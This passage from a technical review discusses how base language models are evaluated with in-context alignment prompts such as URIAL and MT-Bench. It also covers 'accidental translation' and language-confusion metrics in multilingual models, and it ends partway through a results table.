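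| Demonstrations in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Queries without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without queries | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer moved to the next query | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

In classification, demonstrations with random labels had kept most of their benefit, but here random answers removed it, even when they came from the same category. This is probably because a wrong label is still one of the permitted answers, while a paragraph about energy under a question on police interviews gives the model an example of ignoring the question.

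The answers alone did almost as well as complete demonstrations. This suggests that URIAL mostly shows the model what an assistant's answer looks like, and that the model can already connect an answer to a request. The preamble made little difference to these scores, but MT-Bench doesn't test refusals.

The scores without any demonstrations are surprisingly high, and Zhao and colleagues traced this to decoding. With URIAL's greedy decoding and a repetition penalty of 1.15, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 with no demonstrations in one run and 7.00 with URIAL. Without demonstrations, the base model's score changed a lot with temperature. With URIAL, the score held steady except when sampling at temperature 1 from the full range of tokens, and the tuned model was steady throughout. Crediting the demonstrations with the whole 7.00 would overstate their effect, because the decoding settings achieve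 much of it alone.

More demonstrations helped if they were good. Zhao and colleagues drew them from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 carefully constructed examples, and first-question scores rose until the prompt held somewhere between 10 and 30 demonstrations. They also tried 100 SkillMix examples one at a time as a fourth demonstration. The best one raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, which is still below the tuned version's 8.27.

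They then compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. On first questions, Mistral-7B-v0.2 did about equally well either way with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompted score. On follow-up questions, fine-tuning was clearly better for both models.

### Why follow-up questions go badly

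MT-Bench conversations have two turns, a request and a follow-up. Zhao and colleagues compared nine base models prompted with URIAL to the versions their developers had tuned.

| Model | URIAL, turn 1 | URIAL, turn 2 | URIAL, average | Tuned, turn 1 | Tuned, turn 2 | Tuned, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 3.91 | 4.83 | 7.14 | 5.91 | 6.53 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.11 | 7.37 | 7.03 | 7.20 |
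| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 5.75 | 8.29 | 7.42 | 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 6.40 | 8.96 | 8.51 | 8.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 6.13 | 8.27 | 7.73 | 8.00 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 6.67 | 7.31 | 6.39 | 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.27 | 8.06 | 7.21 | 7.64 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 7.14 | 7.71 | 8.78 | 8.25 | 8.52 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 6.50 | 8.96 | 9.03 | 8.99 |

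On the first turn, URIAL beat the tuned version only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the same two models as in the original evaluation. From the first turn to the second, scores fell by an average of 1.8 points with URIAL and 0.6 points for the tuned models. GPT-4-Base lost 2.9 points while the tuned GPT-4 lost none, so the larger drop with URIAL can't be explained only by harder follow-up questions.

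The single-exchange demonstrations are the likely cause, because none of their queries refers to an earlier one. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and then writes "Now say it in a full sentence". The first exchange looks like another demonstration, so the follow-up looks like one more unrelated query, even though it makes no sense without the previous answer.

Two results support this explanation. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 5.68 on second turns without demonstrations and 5.55 with URIAL, and its score fell further as more single-turn demonstrations were added. When Zhao and colleagues gave each of the three demonstrations a second turn, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Mistral-7B-v0.2 gained only 0.13 from the same change, but reached 6.31 with three more two-turn examples in a separate, labelled group. Both models remained at least 0.9 points behind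 their tuned versions, so the missing second turns explain only part of the gap.

### From a score to a latent ability

It is tempting to read a URIAL score as a measure of latent ability, meaning what a base model can do but doesn't reliably do when given a bare request. That reading depends on four premises:

1. A good answer draws on what the model learned in pre-training, because the demonstrations don't teach the task.
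2. A bad answer means that the model lacks the ability, because the prompt has dealt with format and style.
3. Pre-training has not already taught the model to act as an assistant.
4. The same prompt suits every model equally well, so a higher score means a more able model.

### Following instructions without instruction tuning

The claim that good answers draw on pre-training has the best support. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how little it takes to make a base model follow instructions. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 answers with the requests deleted, so the training data didn't show which answer belonged to which request. They also fine-tuned on single tasks, such as writing poems from their titles, and then asked for things like biographies and recipes.

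A judge model compared each result with a copy of Llama-2-7B that had gone through ordinary instruction tuning. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

| What was done to Llama-2-7B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% |
| Training on answers alone | 43.3% |
| Training on mathematics word problems | 23.7% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% |
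| Training on recipes | 14.6% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% |
| No training, three handwritten rules | 24.4% |

The model trained on poems usually wrote ordinary prose when the request wasn't for a poem. The exception was the model trained on chess, which answered nearly everything with a list of moves.

Hewitt and colleagues explain the success of training on answers alone by what they call the response ranking capability. A model has it, for a given pair of requests, if it gives the right answer a higher probability than a good answer to the other request:

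p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

This held for 80.4% of pairs with the base Llama-2-7B and 77.4% after instruction tuning. For example, after the question about Australia, a base model might assign a probability of 0.9 to the Spanish translation exercise on a school worksheet, 0.001 to the sentence naming Canberra, and almost nothing to a recipe for banana bread. The model will almost never write the Canberra sentence, but it already ranks that sentence far above the recipe. Training that makes answers in general more likely can therefore make the right one the most likely. URIAL's demonstrations could work in the same way, which would explain why the answers worked so well without their queries.

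The handwritten rules change the probability of each possible next token w after the text x:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The first rule steadily raises the probability that the answer will end. The second changes the probabilities of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts. For instance, it lowers those of "I" and "We", which often began mistaken refusals. The third is a repetition penalty. The win rate fell from 24.4% to 10.4% without the ending rule, and to 14.3% without the repetition penalty. This fits with the finding that greedy decoding and a repetition penalty account for much of a base model's performance on MT-Bench.

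None of these changes could have taught the model much about biographies or state names, so it must have learned what it needed in pre-training. The win rates are still well below 50% for everything except training on answers. The test consisted of everyday requests, so the experiments provide little evidence about difficult reasoning.

### What a low score can mean

A low score is much weaker evidence of a model's ability than a high one. The fourth demonstration raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61 without changing its weights, so the score with the original prompt must have understated what the model could do. Part of the increase may be an artefact, since Zhao and colleagues picked the demonstration for its effect on MT-Bench scores. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test, also rose, from 7.3% to 8.6%.

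Restyled demonstrations built on different principles also change the result. With those from *RIDE* (2025), the base Mistral-7B-v0.1 outscored its tuned version on three datasets, though that tuned version was fairly easy to beat, as the table of MT-Bench scores shows.

*BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives the most striking figures on how much a prompt can hide a base model's ability. It tested base models on six sets of mathematics and logic problems, using either an instruction of the kind given to tuned models or a plain "Problem" and "Solution" layout. Here are the average scores with and without same-task demonstrations.

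| Base model | Instruction only | Instruction and demonstrations | Plain layout only | Plain layout and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.7 | 22.0 | 13.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 35.6 | 48.2 | 55.4 |

An evaluator who used only the instruction would have concluded that Llama-3.1-70B could hardly do mathematics. *BOSE* comes from Ant Group. The company's technical report on its Ling models, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), gives the same reason for adapting prompts to base models: they follow the required format poorly, which lowers their scores and hides what they can do.

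Better marking can recover some of the lost answers. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) used a small language model to extract the final answer from each base model's output, without showing it the question, so that it couldn't solve the problem itself.

Even so, some gaps between base and tuned models persist when the prompt includes many relevant demonstrations. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, base versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen received 32 same-task demonstrations chosen for similarity and still did worse than the tuned versions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of real-world statistical distributions, reports several tasks on which tuning raised a model's score from zero. The scores alone don't show whether tuning taught the models something new or the base models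 needed a different prompt.

### Assistant text in the training data

Recent models may well have learned to act as assistants during pre-training, because transcripts of chatbot conversations are now common on the web and some developers deliberately add instruction data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model because Llama and Mistral may have been trained on other models' outputs.

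Hewitt and colleagues addressed the problem by repeating their experiments on OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included any instruction data. Training on answers alone gave it a win rate of 43.7%, almost the same as for Llama-2-7B. The effect therefore doesn't require deliberately included instruction data, though ordinary web text could still contain some.

Two models with equal knowledge could get different URIAL scores if one was trained on more chatbot transcripts. That model would probably score higher because its training data contained more text in the prompt's format. This would be a serious problem for a team choosing between two collections of web text, because a few thousand transcripts in one of them could decide the result.

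### Comparing models with one prompt

A URIAL score depends on both the model and the prompt. A defender of the method can still use it to compare models, arguing that every model receives the same text, so any difference in scores must come from the models. The developers call the method "perfectly reproducible" on AI2's project web page, *Tuning-Free Alignment Methods*, but that is true only if evaluators also fix the decoding settings. The example command on the project's code page uses a temperature of 0.3 and a repetition penalty of 1.1, which differ from the settings in the original evaluation.

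A fixed prompt may also suit one model better than another, so a difference in their scores is not necessarily a difference in ability. In the *BOSE* results, Gemma-2-9B was 9 points ahead of Llama-3.1-70B with an instruction and demonstrations, but 4 points behind with the plain layout and demonstrations. AI2's own ranking has a milder case, in which Yi-34B and Mistral-7B tie at 6.67 overall, but Mistral-7B is ahead on first turns and Yi-34B on second turns.

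One way to check a ranking of base models is to see whether their tuned versions come out in the same order. Luan and colleagues measure this with Kendall's rank correlation. For n models, of which P pairs are in the same order on both lists:

τ = 4P / (n(n − 1)) − 1

The nine models in the MT-Bench table form 36 pairs. Ranked by average score, 22 of the pairs are in the same order with URIAL as after tuning. This gives a Kendall's τ of only 0.22, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 is what chance would give. First-turn scores agree slightly more often, on 24 pairs. Llama-2-70B, for example, beats Llama-3-70B by 0.7 points with URIAL but loses to it by 1.5 points after tuning. GPT-4-Base scores below Mistral-7B-v0.1, though it is hard to believe it was the less able model.

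This test is harsh because developers tuned their models in different ways, and the later Llama models probably benefited from better tuning as well as better pre-training. A fairer comparison would give every base model the same tuning. Luan and colleagues did this with 16 checkpoints of their own small models, though with same-task demonstrations. The average correlation was 0.07 with the instruction alone and 0.26 with their improved prompt. The improved prompt had reached 0.78 on six Llama models of very different sizes. Base scores may therefore separate very different models well but similar ones poorly, such as models trained on two similar collections of text.

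In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models and compared them with base models that were given demonstrations of the same task. They found a statistically significant correlation between base and tuned performance across tasks, and the tuned models could not solve any of the tasks that the base models failed even with demonstrations. A base model that is better at summarising than at logic will therefore probably stay that way after tuning, but the correlation is not direct evidence of which of two base models would make the better assistant.

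## What accidental translation is

A base model given a question in Spanish may answer in English or translate the question instead of answering it. The term "accidental translation" can cover both, but *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for a narrower case, in which a multilingual model translated answers it should have copied.

### Copying an answer from a passage

mT5 is a family of five models with between 300 million and 13 billion parameters. Google researchers pre-trained them on web text in 101 languages by hiding short stretches of text and having the models fill them in. Xue and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on English reading comprehension. Every example had a passage, a question, and an answer that appeared word for word in the passage.

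They tested the fine-tuned models on XQuAD, which sets the same task in languages such as Spanish, Greek and Thai. They call this "zero-shot" because the models had seen no examples of the task in those languages. (In prompting, the same word means that the prompt contains no demonstrations.)

mT5 writes its answer token by token, so it can produce text that isn't in the passage. Xue and colleagues call such an answer an illegal prediction. T5, the English-only predecessor of mT5, had learned to avoid illegal predictions completely on an English test. On XQuAD, they accounted for a noticeable part of mT5's mistakes at every model size, and most belonged to one of three types. These examples come from the largest model.

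| Type | Text in the passage | Model's answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 27 - 30％ | 27 - 30% | An ordinary percent sign replaced a wide one |
| Grammatical adjustment | строками битов | строки битов | Russian for "bit strings", in a different grammatical case |
| Accidental translation | seis años | six years | The whole Spanish phrase became English |
| Accidental translation | Zweiten Weltkrieg | the Second World War | The whole German phrase became English |
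| Accidental translation | 新英格兰爱国者队 | New英格兰爱国者队 | Only the start of "New England Patriots" became English |
| Accidental translation | хлоропласт | chlorопласт | The Russian for "chloroplast" now begins in English letters |

An illegal prediction can still be a good answer. Normalisation only swaps a character for an equivalent one, and software can reverse it by converting both texts to a standard form. Normalisation accounted for most of the largest model's illegal predictions in Thai, Chinese and Hindi. Grammatical adjustments were most common in languages with many case endings, such as Russian, Turkish and German. A phrase copied from the middle of a sentence may have the wrong ending for a free-standing answer. Native speakers judged the model's adjusted Russian and Arabic answers correct and the reference answers ungrammatical.

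Accidental translation occurred in every XQuAD language and at every model size. It was most common in the two smallest models, where Xue and colleagues found it in half or more of the illegal predictions in each language. Greek and Russian had many of the illegal predictions. Full translations such as "six years" were less common than partial ones, in which the model wrote a token or two of English before returning to the right language. Xue and colleagues thought it remarkable that mT5 could translate at all, since it had never trained on pairs of translated sentences.

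### Mixing other languages back in

Restricting the model to spans of text from the passage would prevent illegal predictions. Xue and colleagues decided against this because it wouldn't work for tasks such as summarisation, where nobody can list the permitted answers in advance. They suspected that English-only fine-tuning had made tokens in other languages less and less probable, so they included some training on those languages during fine-tuning.

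For this they reused the pre-training task, mixing it into the English question answering at a ratio of 1 to 100. They also changed how often each language appeared. In pre-training, the probability of drawing an example from a language L depended on the number of examples in that language, |L|, and an exponent α:

p(L) ∝ |L|^α

With α = 1, a language with 1,000 times as much text as another would appear 1,000 times as often. Lower values reduce this ratio. With α = 0.3, the value used in pre-training, the ratio would be about eight. Xue and colleagues lowered α to 0.1 for the mixture, which would reduce it to about two.

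This cut illegal predictions by more than 70% in the two smallest models. The figure includes all three types of illegal prediction, so it does not directly measure the drop in accidental translations. The added text contained no questions and answers in other languages, which suggests that the models already had the ability to answer in Greek or Russian and mainly needed to keep using it.

Later work found an even simpler remedy: lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks*, fine-tuned mT5 and another multilingual model, mBART, on English summarisation and question answering at different learning rates. At higher rates, the models answered in English when tested in other languages. At lower rates that still taught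 the task, the problem almost disappeared. English scores were usually slightly better at the higher rates, so a developer who chose the rate by English score could easily make the problem worse.

### Three failures with one name

All of these experiments used fine-tuned models. Base models have not been fine-tuned on English answers, so applying "accidental translation" to them extends the original term. A base model may produce the same kind of output for other reasons, and remedies such as a lower fine-tuning rate have no direct equivalent for base models.

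The extended term covers three failures, shown here with invented outputs for "¿Cuál es la capital de Australia?"

| Failure | Output | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the answer is in English | La capital of Australia es Canberra. | Yes |
| The whole answer is in English | The capital of Australia is Canberra. | Yes |
| The model translates the request | What is the capital of Australia? | No |

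Partial slips were typical in mT5, and they also occur in much larger, instruction-tuned models. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, give an example from Command R, a model by their company, Cohere. A user asked in Korean for a short text about digital citizenship, and the model wrote it in Korean except for one "would" mid-sentence.

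*Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* (Li and Murray, 2023) uses "accidental translation" for whole answers in the wrong language too. Li and Murray fine-tuned mT5 to summarise English how-to articles, then gave it articles in Chinese and Korean. For a Chinese article about giving up alcohol, it produced a relevant summary, but in English, advising the reader to speak to a doctor and understand the dangers of drinking.

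Translating the request is mainly a problem for base models. Marchisio and colleagues found that Command R Base often translated a non-English instruction instead of carrying it out, so they added demonstrations to the prompt. The model may still have understood the instruction, since some texts, such as phrasebooks, follow a sentence with its translation.

"Translation" fits some of these outputs better than others. mT5's input contained "seis años" and it wrote "six years", which is translation in the usual sense. Turning a Spanish question into an English one is too. But when a model answers an open question in English, there may be no Spanish answer to translate. The word then describes the result rather than the process, because the output alone can't show whether the model composed an answer in Spanish first.

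An evaluator needs to record these failures separately, because the English sentence naming Canberra is good evidence that the model has learned the fact, while the English version of the question is no evidence either way. A check that only identifies the language of the output would score both the same.

A model can also combine them. It might translate the question and then answer the translation, or answer correctly in Spanish and then add an English version on the next line, as in a phrasebook. In the second case, a stop string that ended the output at the line break would hide the fault by leaving only the correct answer.

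### Related terms

**Off-target translation** is an older term from machine translation, where the user does ask for a translation but gets it in the wrong language. In *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020) trained systems on sentence pairs that always had English on one side, then asked them to translate between other languages, such as French to German. One output began in French and ended in English: "Les Member States have been consultedés and have approved this proposal." For another sentence, the system copied the French without translating it, which is also an off-target error.

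Most off-target outputs in this kind of system are in English. In *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023), where English was again the common language of the training pairs, the share was 77%. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that, in 12 translation directions, nearly all off-target outputs were in English or the language of the original sentence. Only 1.1% were in another language, which is close to the language detector's error rate.

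**Source-language hallucination** is closest to what Xue and colleagues described. *mmT5* (Pfeiffer, Piccinno and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for text with the right meaning in the wrong language. Its comparison model wrote "two" for a German question whose answer was "zwei". For "mehrere Jahre" (several years), the model wrote "more ere Jahre", apparently translating the first piece of "mehrere" and copying the rest. "Hallucination" usually means that a model has made something up, but that is not the problem here.

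The "source language" in "source-language hallucination" is the language of the fine-tuning examples, which need not be English. A base model has not been fine-tuned, so it has no source language in this sense. When Pfeiffer and colleagues fine-tuned models on summaries in Arabic, English, Japanese and Chinese, most of the models tended to answer in one of those four when tested on other languages. The comparison model used the right language in only 7% of cases. A version with a separate small set of weights for each language, and with part of the model frozen during fine-tuning, reached 99%. Chirkova and Nikoulina treat "source-language hallucination", "accidental translation" and "catastrophic forgetting" as names for the same problem. The last of these refers to the loss of languages absent from fine-tuning.

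**Language confusion** is the broadest of these terms. Marchisio and colleagues use it for any failure to write in the language the user wants, and they distinguish three levels:

- At the word level, isolated foreign words appear in the text, like the "would" in the Korean answer.
- At the line level, some lines are in the wrong language. The Mixtral model began a Chinese answer about the uses of oil in Chinese, then switched to German while listing cooking methods.
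- At the level of the full response, everything is in the wrong language. Asked in Japanese about the effects of rowing exercise, Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote an article in English.

In the monolingual setting, where the user writes in Spanish and expects Spanish, an English translation of the request is both accidental translation and language confusion. In the cross-lingual setting, where the request names another language for the answer, accidental translation can occur without language confusion. For example, if a user writes "Reply in French. What is the capital of Australia?" and the model produces "Quelle est la capitale de l'Australie ?", the output is entirely in French, as requested, but the model has translated the question instead of answering it.

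**Code-switching** is moving between languages on purpose or out of habit. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) defines it as a shift from one language to another within a single utterance, and notes that it is most common among people who are similarly fluent in both. Marchisio and colleagues use "language confusion" only for erroneous switches, not natural ones.

A sentence that mixes languages could be accidental translation or ordinary code-switching, depending on who reads it. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), participants did a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed the task when the switching was predictable, but enjoyed it less and did worse when the chatbot switched at random or produced unnatural combinations such as "la fork". These users accepted mixed language as long as it followed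 the patterns of bilingual speakers.

### Hard cases

Under a workable definition, an output that answers a request contains accidental translation when some of its text is in an unexpected language, nobody asked for that language, and the expected language has its own usual way to express the same thing. Outputs that only copy or translate the request need a separate check for whether the model has answered at all. Four cases show where the definition is easy to apply and where it requires judgement.

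#### A brand name in an Arabic answer

An Arabic answer that mentions "Samsung" in Latin letters is usually fine, because many Arabic writers would do the same. But "New英格兰爱国者队" is an accidental translation, because the passage had an established Chinese name for the team and the model replaced part of it with English.

This distinction is hard to check automatically. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) defines a confusion point as a place where the tokens available for sampling include one in a different language from the last token. Taken literally, that could include the point just before "Samsung". Marchisio and colleagues look for English words in Arabic text, but leave capitalised words out of their word list because these are often names or acronyms. Their check would therefore probably also miss a stray "Monday" in an Arabic sentence. They also removed many questions about American brands,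 presidents and parks.

*TLPO* (2026), which describes a training method for reducing language confusion, deals with the uncertainty by testing under two rules, one that treats English tokens as neutral and a stricter one that treats all unwanted English as confusion. The paper warns that training a model to follow the stricter rule can make it less accurate, because English terms sometimes have precise meanings. Reporting both results seems sensible for technical subjects, where even fluent speakers disagree about which English terms are normal.

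#### A bare number

An answer that is only "1913" or "Canberra" looks the same in Spanish and English, so there is nothing to translate. Numbers written as words differ between languages, so "two" in place of the German "zwei" counts as an error.

Short answers of this kind are common in some tests. Li and Murray found that 16% of the answers in TyDi QA, a multilingual reading comprehension test, were pure numbers, and 50.6% were mostly numbers, such as times and dates. A model could get many of these right without being able to write a sentence in the language. Chirkova and Nikoulina therefore left out questions whose reference answers contained numbers. Marchisio and colleagues removed questions that a single word or phrase could answer, and ran their language detector only on lines of more than four words because it is unreliable on shorter ones. These choices make the language scores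 more reliable, but the scores apply only to longer answers.

#### A correct English answer to a Hindi question

In the monolingual setting, this is a clear failure because the user wrote in Hindi and implicitly asked for an answer in Hindi. The answer may still be factually correct, so an evaluator should score its content and language separately.

Outside a test, it is harder to say which language the user expects. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study of how multilingual people switch languages with conversational AI, describes how the normal choice of language depends on the conversation partner, the topic and the situation. People who are used to software in one dominant language may also expect that language whatever the topic. Some Hindi speakers, for example, might be content with an English answer to a programming question. A benchmark can't settle this for every user, but it can state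 the expected language in its instructions or scoring rules.

#### Drift into a third language

The wrong language is not always English. In *LANGBRIDGE*, Yoon, Jang and colleagues (2024) connected the part of mT5 that reads text to Orca 2, a language model specialised in reasoning, mostly in English. They trained the combined model only on English data, then tested it on other languages. In one Bengali task, the model had to decide which of two nearly identical sentences was sarcastic. It repeated the Bengali options in Chinese, although neither the request nor the reasoning it had been trained to write was in Chinese.

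Yoon and colleagues call this accidental translation, and it fits the definition above because nobody asked for Chinese. They suggest that mT5 gives Orca 2 similar representations of sentences in several languages. They examined 178 explanations that the 15-billion-parameter version wrote for this task, the combination of version and task with the most such errors among those they tested. Eight contained Chinese, Danish, Hindi, Japanese, Marathi or Turkish. Another seven contained Bengali, which they counted separately.

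They did not count English as an error, because they had designed the system to reason in English regardless of the question's language. By their standard, about 4% of the explanations contained accidental translation. If they had expected explanations in Bengali, nearly all 178 would have counted as accidental translation.

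## How often base models use the wrong language

To count wrong-language answers, an evaluator must first decide which language each answer should be in. Marchisio and colleagues did this for 15 languages in the Language Confusion Benchmark, which several later studies have reused. The languages are Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese.

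### The requests

The monolingual part of the benchmark has 2,600 requests, each of which should be answered in its own language. Most are short, everyday questions. One Spanish example is how to escape from a helicopter trapped in water. Some of the requests come from native speakers. Others are machine translations, and fluent speakers have not corrected all of them.

The cross-lingual part has 4,500 requests in English, each with an instruction to answer in one of the other 14 languages. The instruction comes at the start ("Respond in French"), at the end, or inside the request ("Generate an essay in Korean"). A third of these requests are complex tasks with a median length of 159 words. In one, the model must extract statistical methods from a text, write five fill-in-the-blank questions and summarise the text in 100 words, all in Turkish.

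The cross-lingual score therefore depends partly on how well a model follows instructions, which puts base models at a particular disadvantage. The tuned version of Command R answered in the right language about 86% of the time when the instruction stood alone at the start or end, but 69% when it was inside the request. GPT-4o passed 97.4% of the simplest requests and 82.1% of the complex ones.

Models could write up to 100 tokens per request, sampled at a temperature of 0.3 with a top-p of 0.75. The limit reduces the compute needed, but the test misses any language switch that comes later. For example, a model that gives a long Spanish answer and then adds an English translation could pass.

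### Pass rates by line and by word

Software splits each response at the line breaks, and fastText, a language identification program, labels each line. A response passes only if every line is in the wanted language. The line-level pass rate (LPR) is the share of responses that pass:

LPR = responses with no wrong line / all responses

The word-level pass rate (WPR) covers only the responses that passed the line check:

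WPR = responses with no wrong line and no wrong word / responses with no wrong line

The language confusion pass rate (LCPR) is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one:

LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

Command R Base shows why the combined rate is useful. In the cross-lingual setting, it had an LPR of 1.1% and a WPR of 100.0%, so its LCPR is 2 × 1.1 × 100.0 / 101.1, or about 2.2%. An ordinary average would have been 50.6%. The WPR looks perfect because it excludes the 98.9% of responses that had already failed the line-level check, such as answers written entirely in English. For Arabic, Korean and Russian, the LPR was 0.0% but the published WPR was still 100.0%, apparently based on no responses.

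The word check looks for English words in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian, but in languages with the Latin alphabet it looks only for characters from other scripts. "La capital of Australia es Canberra" would therefore pass the word check, and it would fail the line check only if fastText classified the whole line as English. This makes the benchmark poor at detecting partial accidental translation into English in languages such as Spanish or German. Marchisio and colleagues considered word-level confusion rarer in these languages, but their check could not have counted stray English words in them.

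### Base models and their tuned versions

If base models tended to answer in English, they would do badly in the monolingual setting. Marchisio and colleagues compared four base models with their tuned versions and highlighted the results for six languages: Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. The table gives the line-level pass rates for these six languages and for all 15.

| Model | Base, six languages | Tuned, six languages | Base, all 15 | Tuned, all 15 |
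|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% | 97.5% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% | 94.8% | 46.0% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% | 86.3% | 98.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% | 82.1% | 99.2% |

The base models mostly stayed in the language of the request, as their training would suggest, since text that begins in Korean usually continues in Korean. The tuned Llama models did worst, tending to reply in English. The contrast looks starker in the six languages than it is overall. The tuned Llama 2 passed none of the Korean requests but 95.7% of the Spanish ones.

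Marchisio and colleagues say in their abstract that base models and English-centric tuned models are "more prone to language confusion". Their results for base models support this with Command R and Command R+, but the Llama base models were less prone to it than the tuned ones. The languages in the tuning data explain the results better than whether a model was tuned. When Command R Base was tuned on English examples only, its monolingual pass rate fell from 86.2% to 77.8%, and further training on English preferences lowered it to 74.3%. When other languages made up just 10% of the tuning examples, the rate rose to 98.3%.

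A more capable base model is not necessarily better at staying in the right language. Command R+ is larger and stronger than Command R, but its base version passed less often than Command R's. Llama 3 also did slightly worse than Llama 2. Chance probably explains little of the larger gaps, since five runs of the tuned Command R all gave monolingual rates between 98.3% and 98.8%.

### Passing without answering

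The benchmark checks only the language of a response, so a model passes if it responds to a Spanish question with more Spanish questions, and fails if it answers correctly in English. The base Llama 2's 98.5% score therefore does not mean that it answered 98.5% of the requests, or that a Korean speaker would find it more useful than the tuned version.

A model can usually write in the right language and still give poor answers. Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a tuned model with only half a billion parameters. Its LCPR in Indonesian was 81.4% in the monolingual setting. Native speakers also graded a sample of 30 of its Indonesian answers to a different set of questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average grades were 1.83 for naturalness, 1.50 for relevance and 1.70 for correctness.

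The same gap is likely to be wider for base models given a bare request, because they may not attempt an answer at all.

### Demonstrations in other languages

Marchisio and colleagues chose five pairs of English requests and answers as demonstrations for Command R Base and translated them with Google Translate. The prompt had "Q:" before each request and "A:" before each answer. In their published example, the demonstration is an English request about how to choose a cheese, with an instruction to write in French, followed by a French answer. The real request is about the difference between pets and cattle, with an instruction to reply in Arabic.

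The demonstrations were never in the language being tested, so that they would show the model the task without revealing which language to use.

| Prompt for Command R Base | Monolingual LPR | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual LPR | Cross-lingual WPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 86.2% | 98.7% | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Template, no demonstrations | 85.3% | 99.7% | 20.9% | 97.0% |
| Template, one demonstration | 94.1% | 100.0% | 90.7% | 98.6% |
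| Template, five demonstrations | 99.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 99.7% |

The low rate of responses in the requested language in the cross-lingual setting, 1.1%, is not very surprising because the prompt was English text that happened to contain the words "Reply in Arabic", and English text usually continues in English. The template made it clearer that an answer should come next, which raised the rate to 20.9%. Adding a single demonstration produced most of the remaining improvement.

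The model's pass rate in Arabic rose from 3.3% with the template to 83.8% with one demonstration and 91.0% with five. A French answer about cheese cannot have taught the model Arabic, so it must already have been able to write it. The demonstration could have taught it that the text after "A:" answers the question and is in whichever language the instruction names. The model seems to have learned mostly this relation between the instruction and the answer, because if it had copied the demonstration's language, it would have answered in French and failed.

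In the monolingual setting, the model has to infer from the demonstrations that it should answer in the language of the question. A single Spanish question with a Spanish answer is ambiguous, because it could mean "answer in the language of the question" or "answer in Spanish". This ambiguity may explain why the model passed 86.3% of the French requests with the template, only 47.5% with one demonstration, and 98.3% with five. Demonstrations in several languages would rule out the reading that every answer should be in the same language.

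The template alone barely changed the monolingual average, but it raised the rate in Hindi from 81.0% to 98.9% and lowered it in Vietnamese from 83.0% to 49.0%. An evaluator who works in one language should therefore check the figures for that language before adopting a template.

The prompt with five demonstrations reached 95.0% in the cross-lingual setting, compared with 89.4% for the best version that Marchisio and colleagues tuned from the same base model. A prompt can therefore solve much of the problem without any change to the weights, at least for this model and these hand-picked examples. This result doesn't show that the answers were as good.

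Demonstrations can also lower pass rates. When Marchisio and colleagues gave the tuned Command R one demonstration as an earlier exchange in a conversation, its cross-lingual pass rate rose from 68.1% to 82.9%, but its monolingual pass rate fell from 98.6% to 68.3%.

| Language of the request | Tuned Command R, no demonstration | Tuned Command R, one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.5% | 5.5% |
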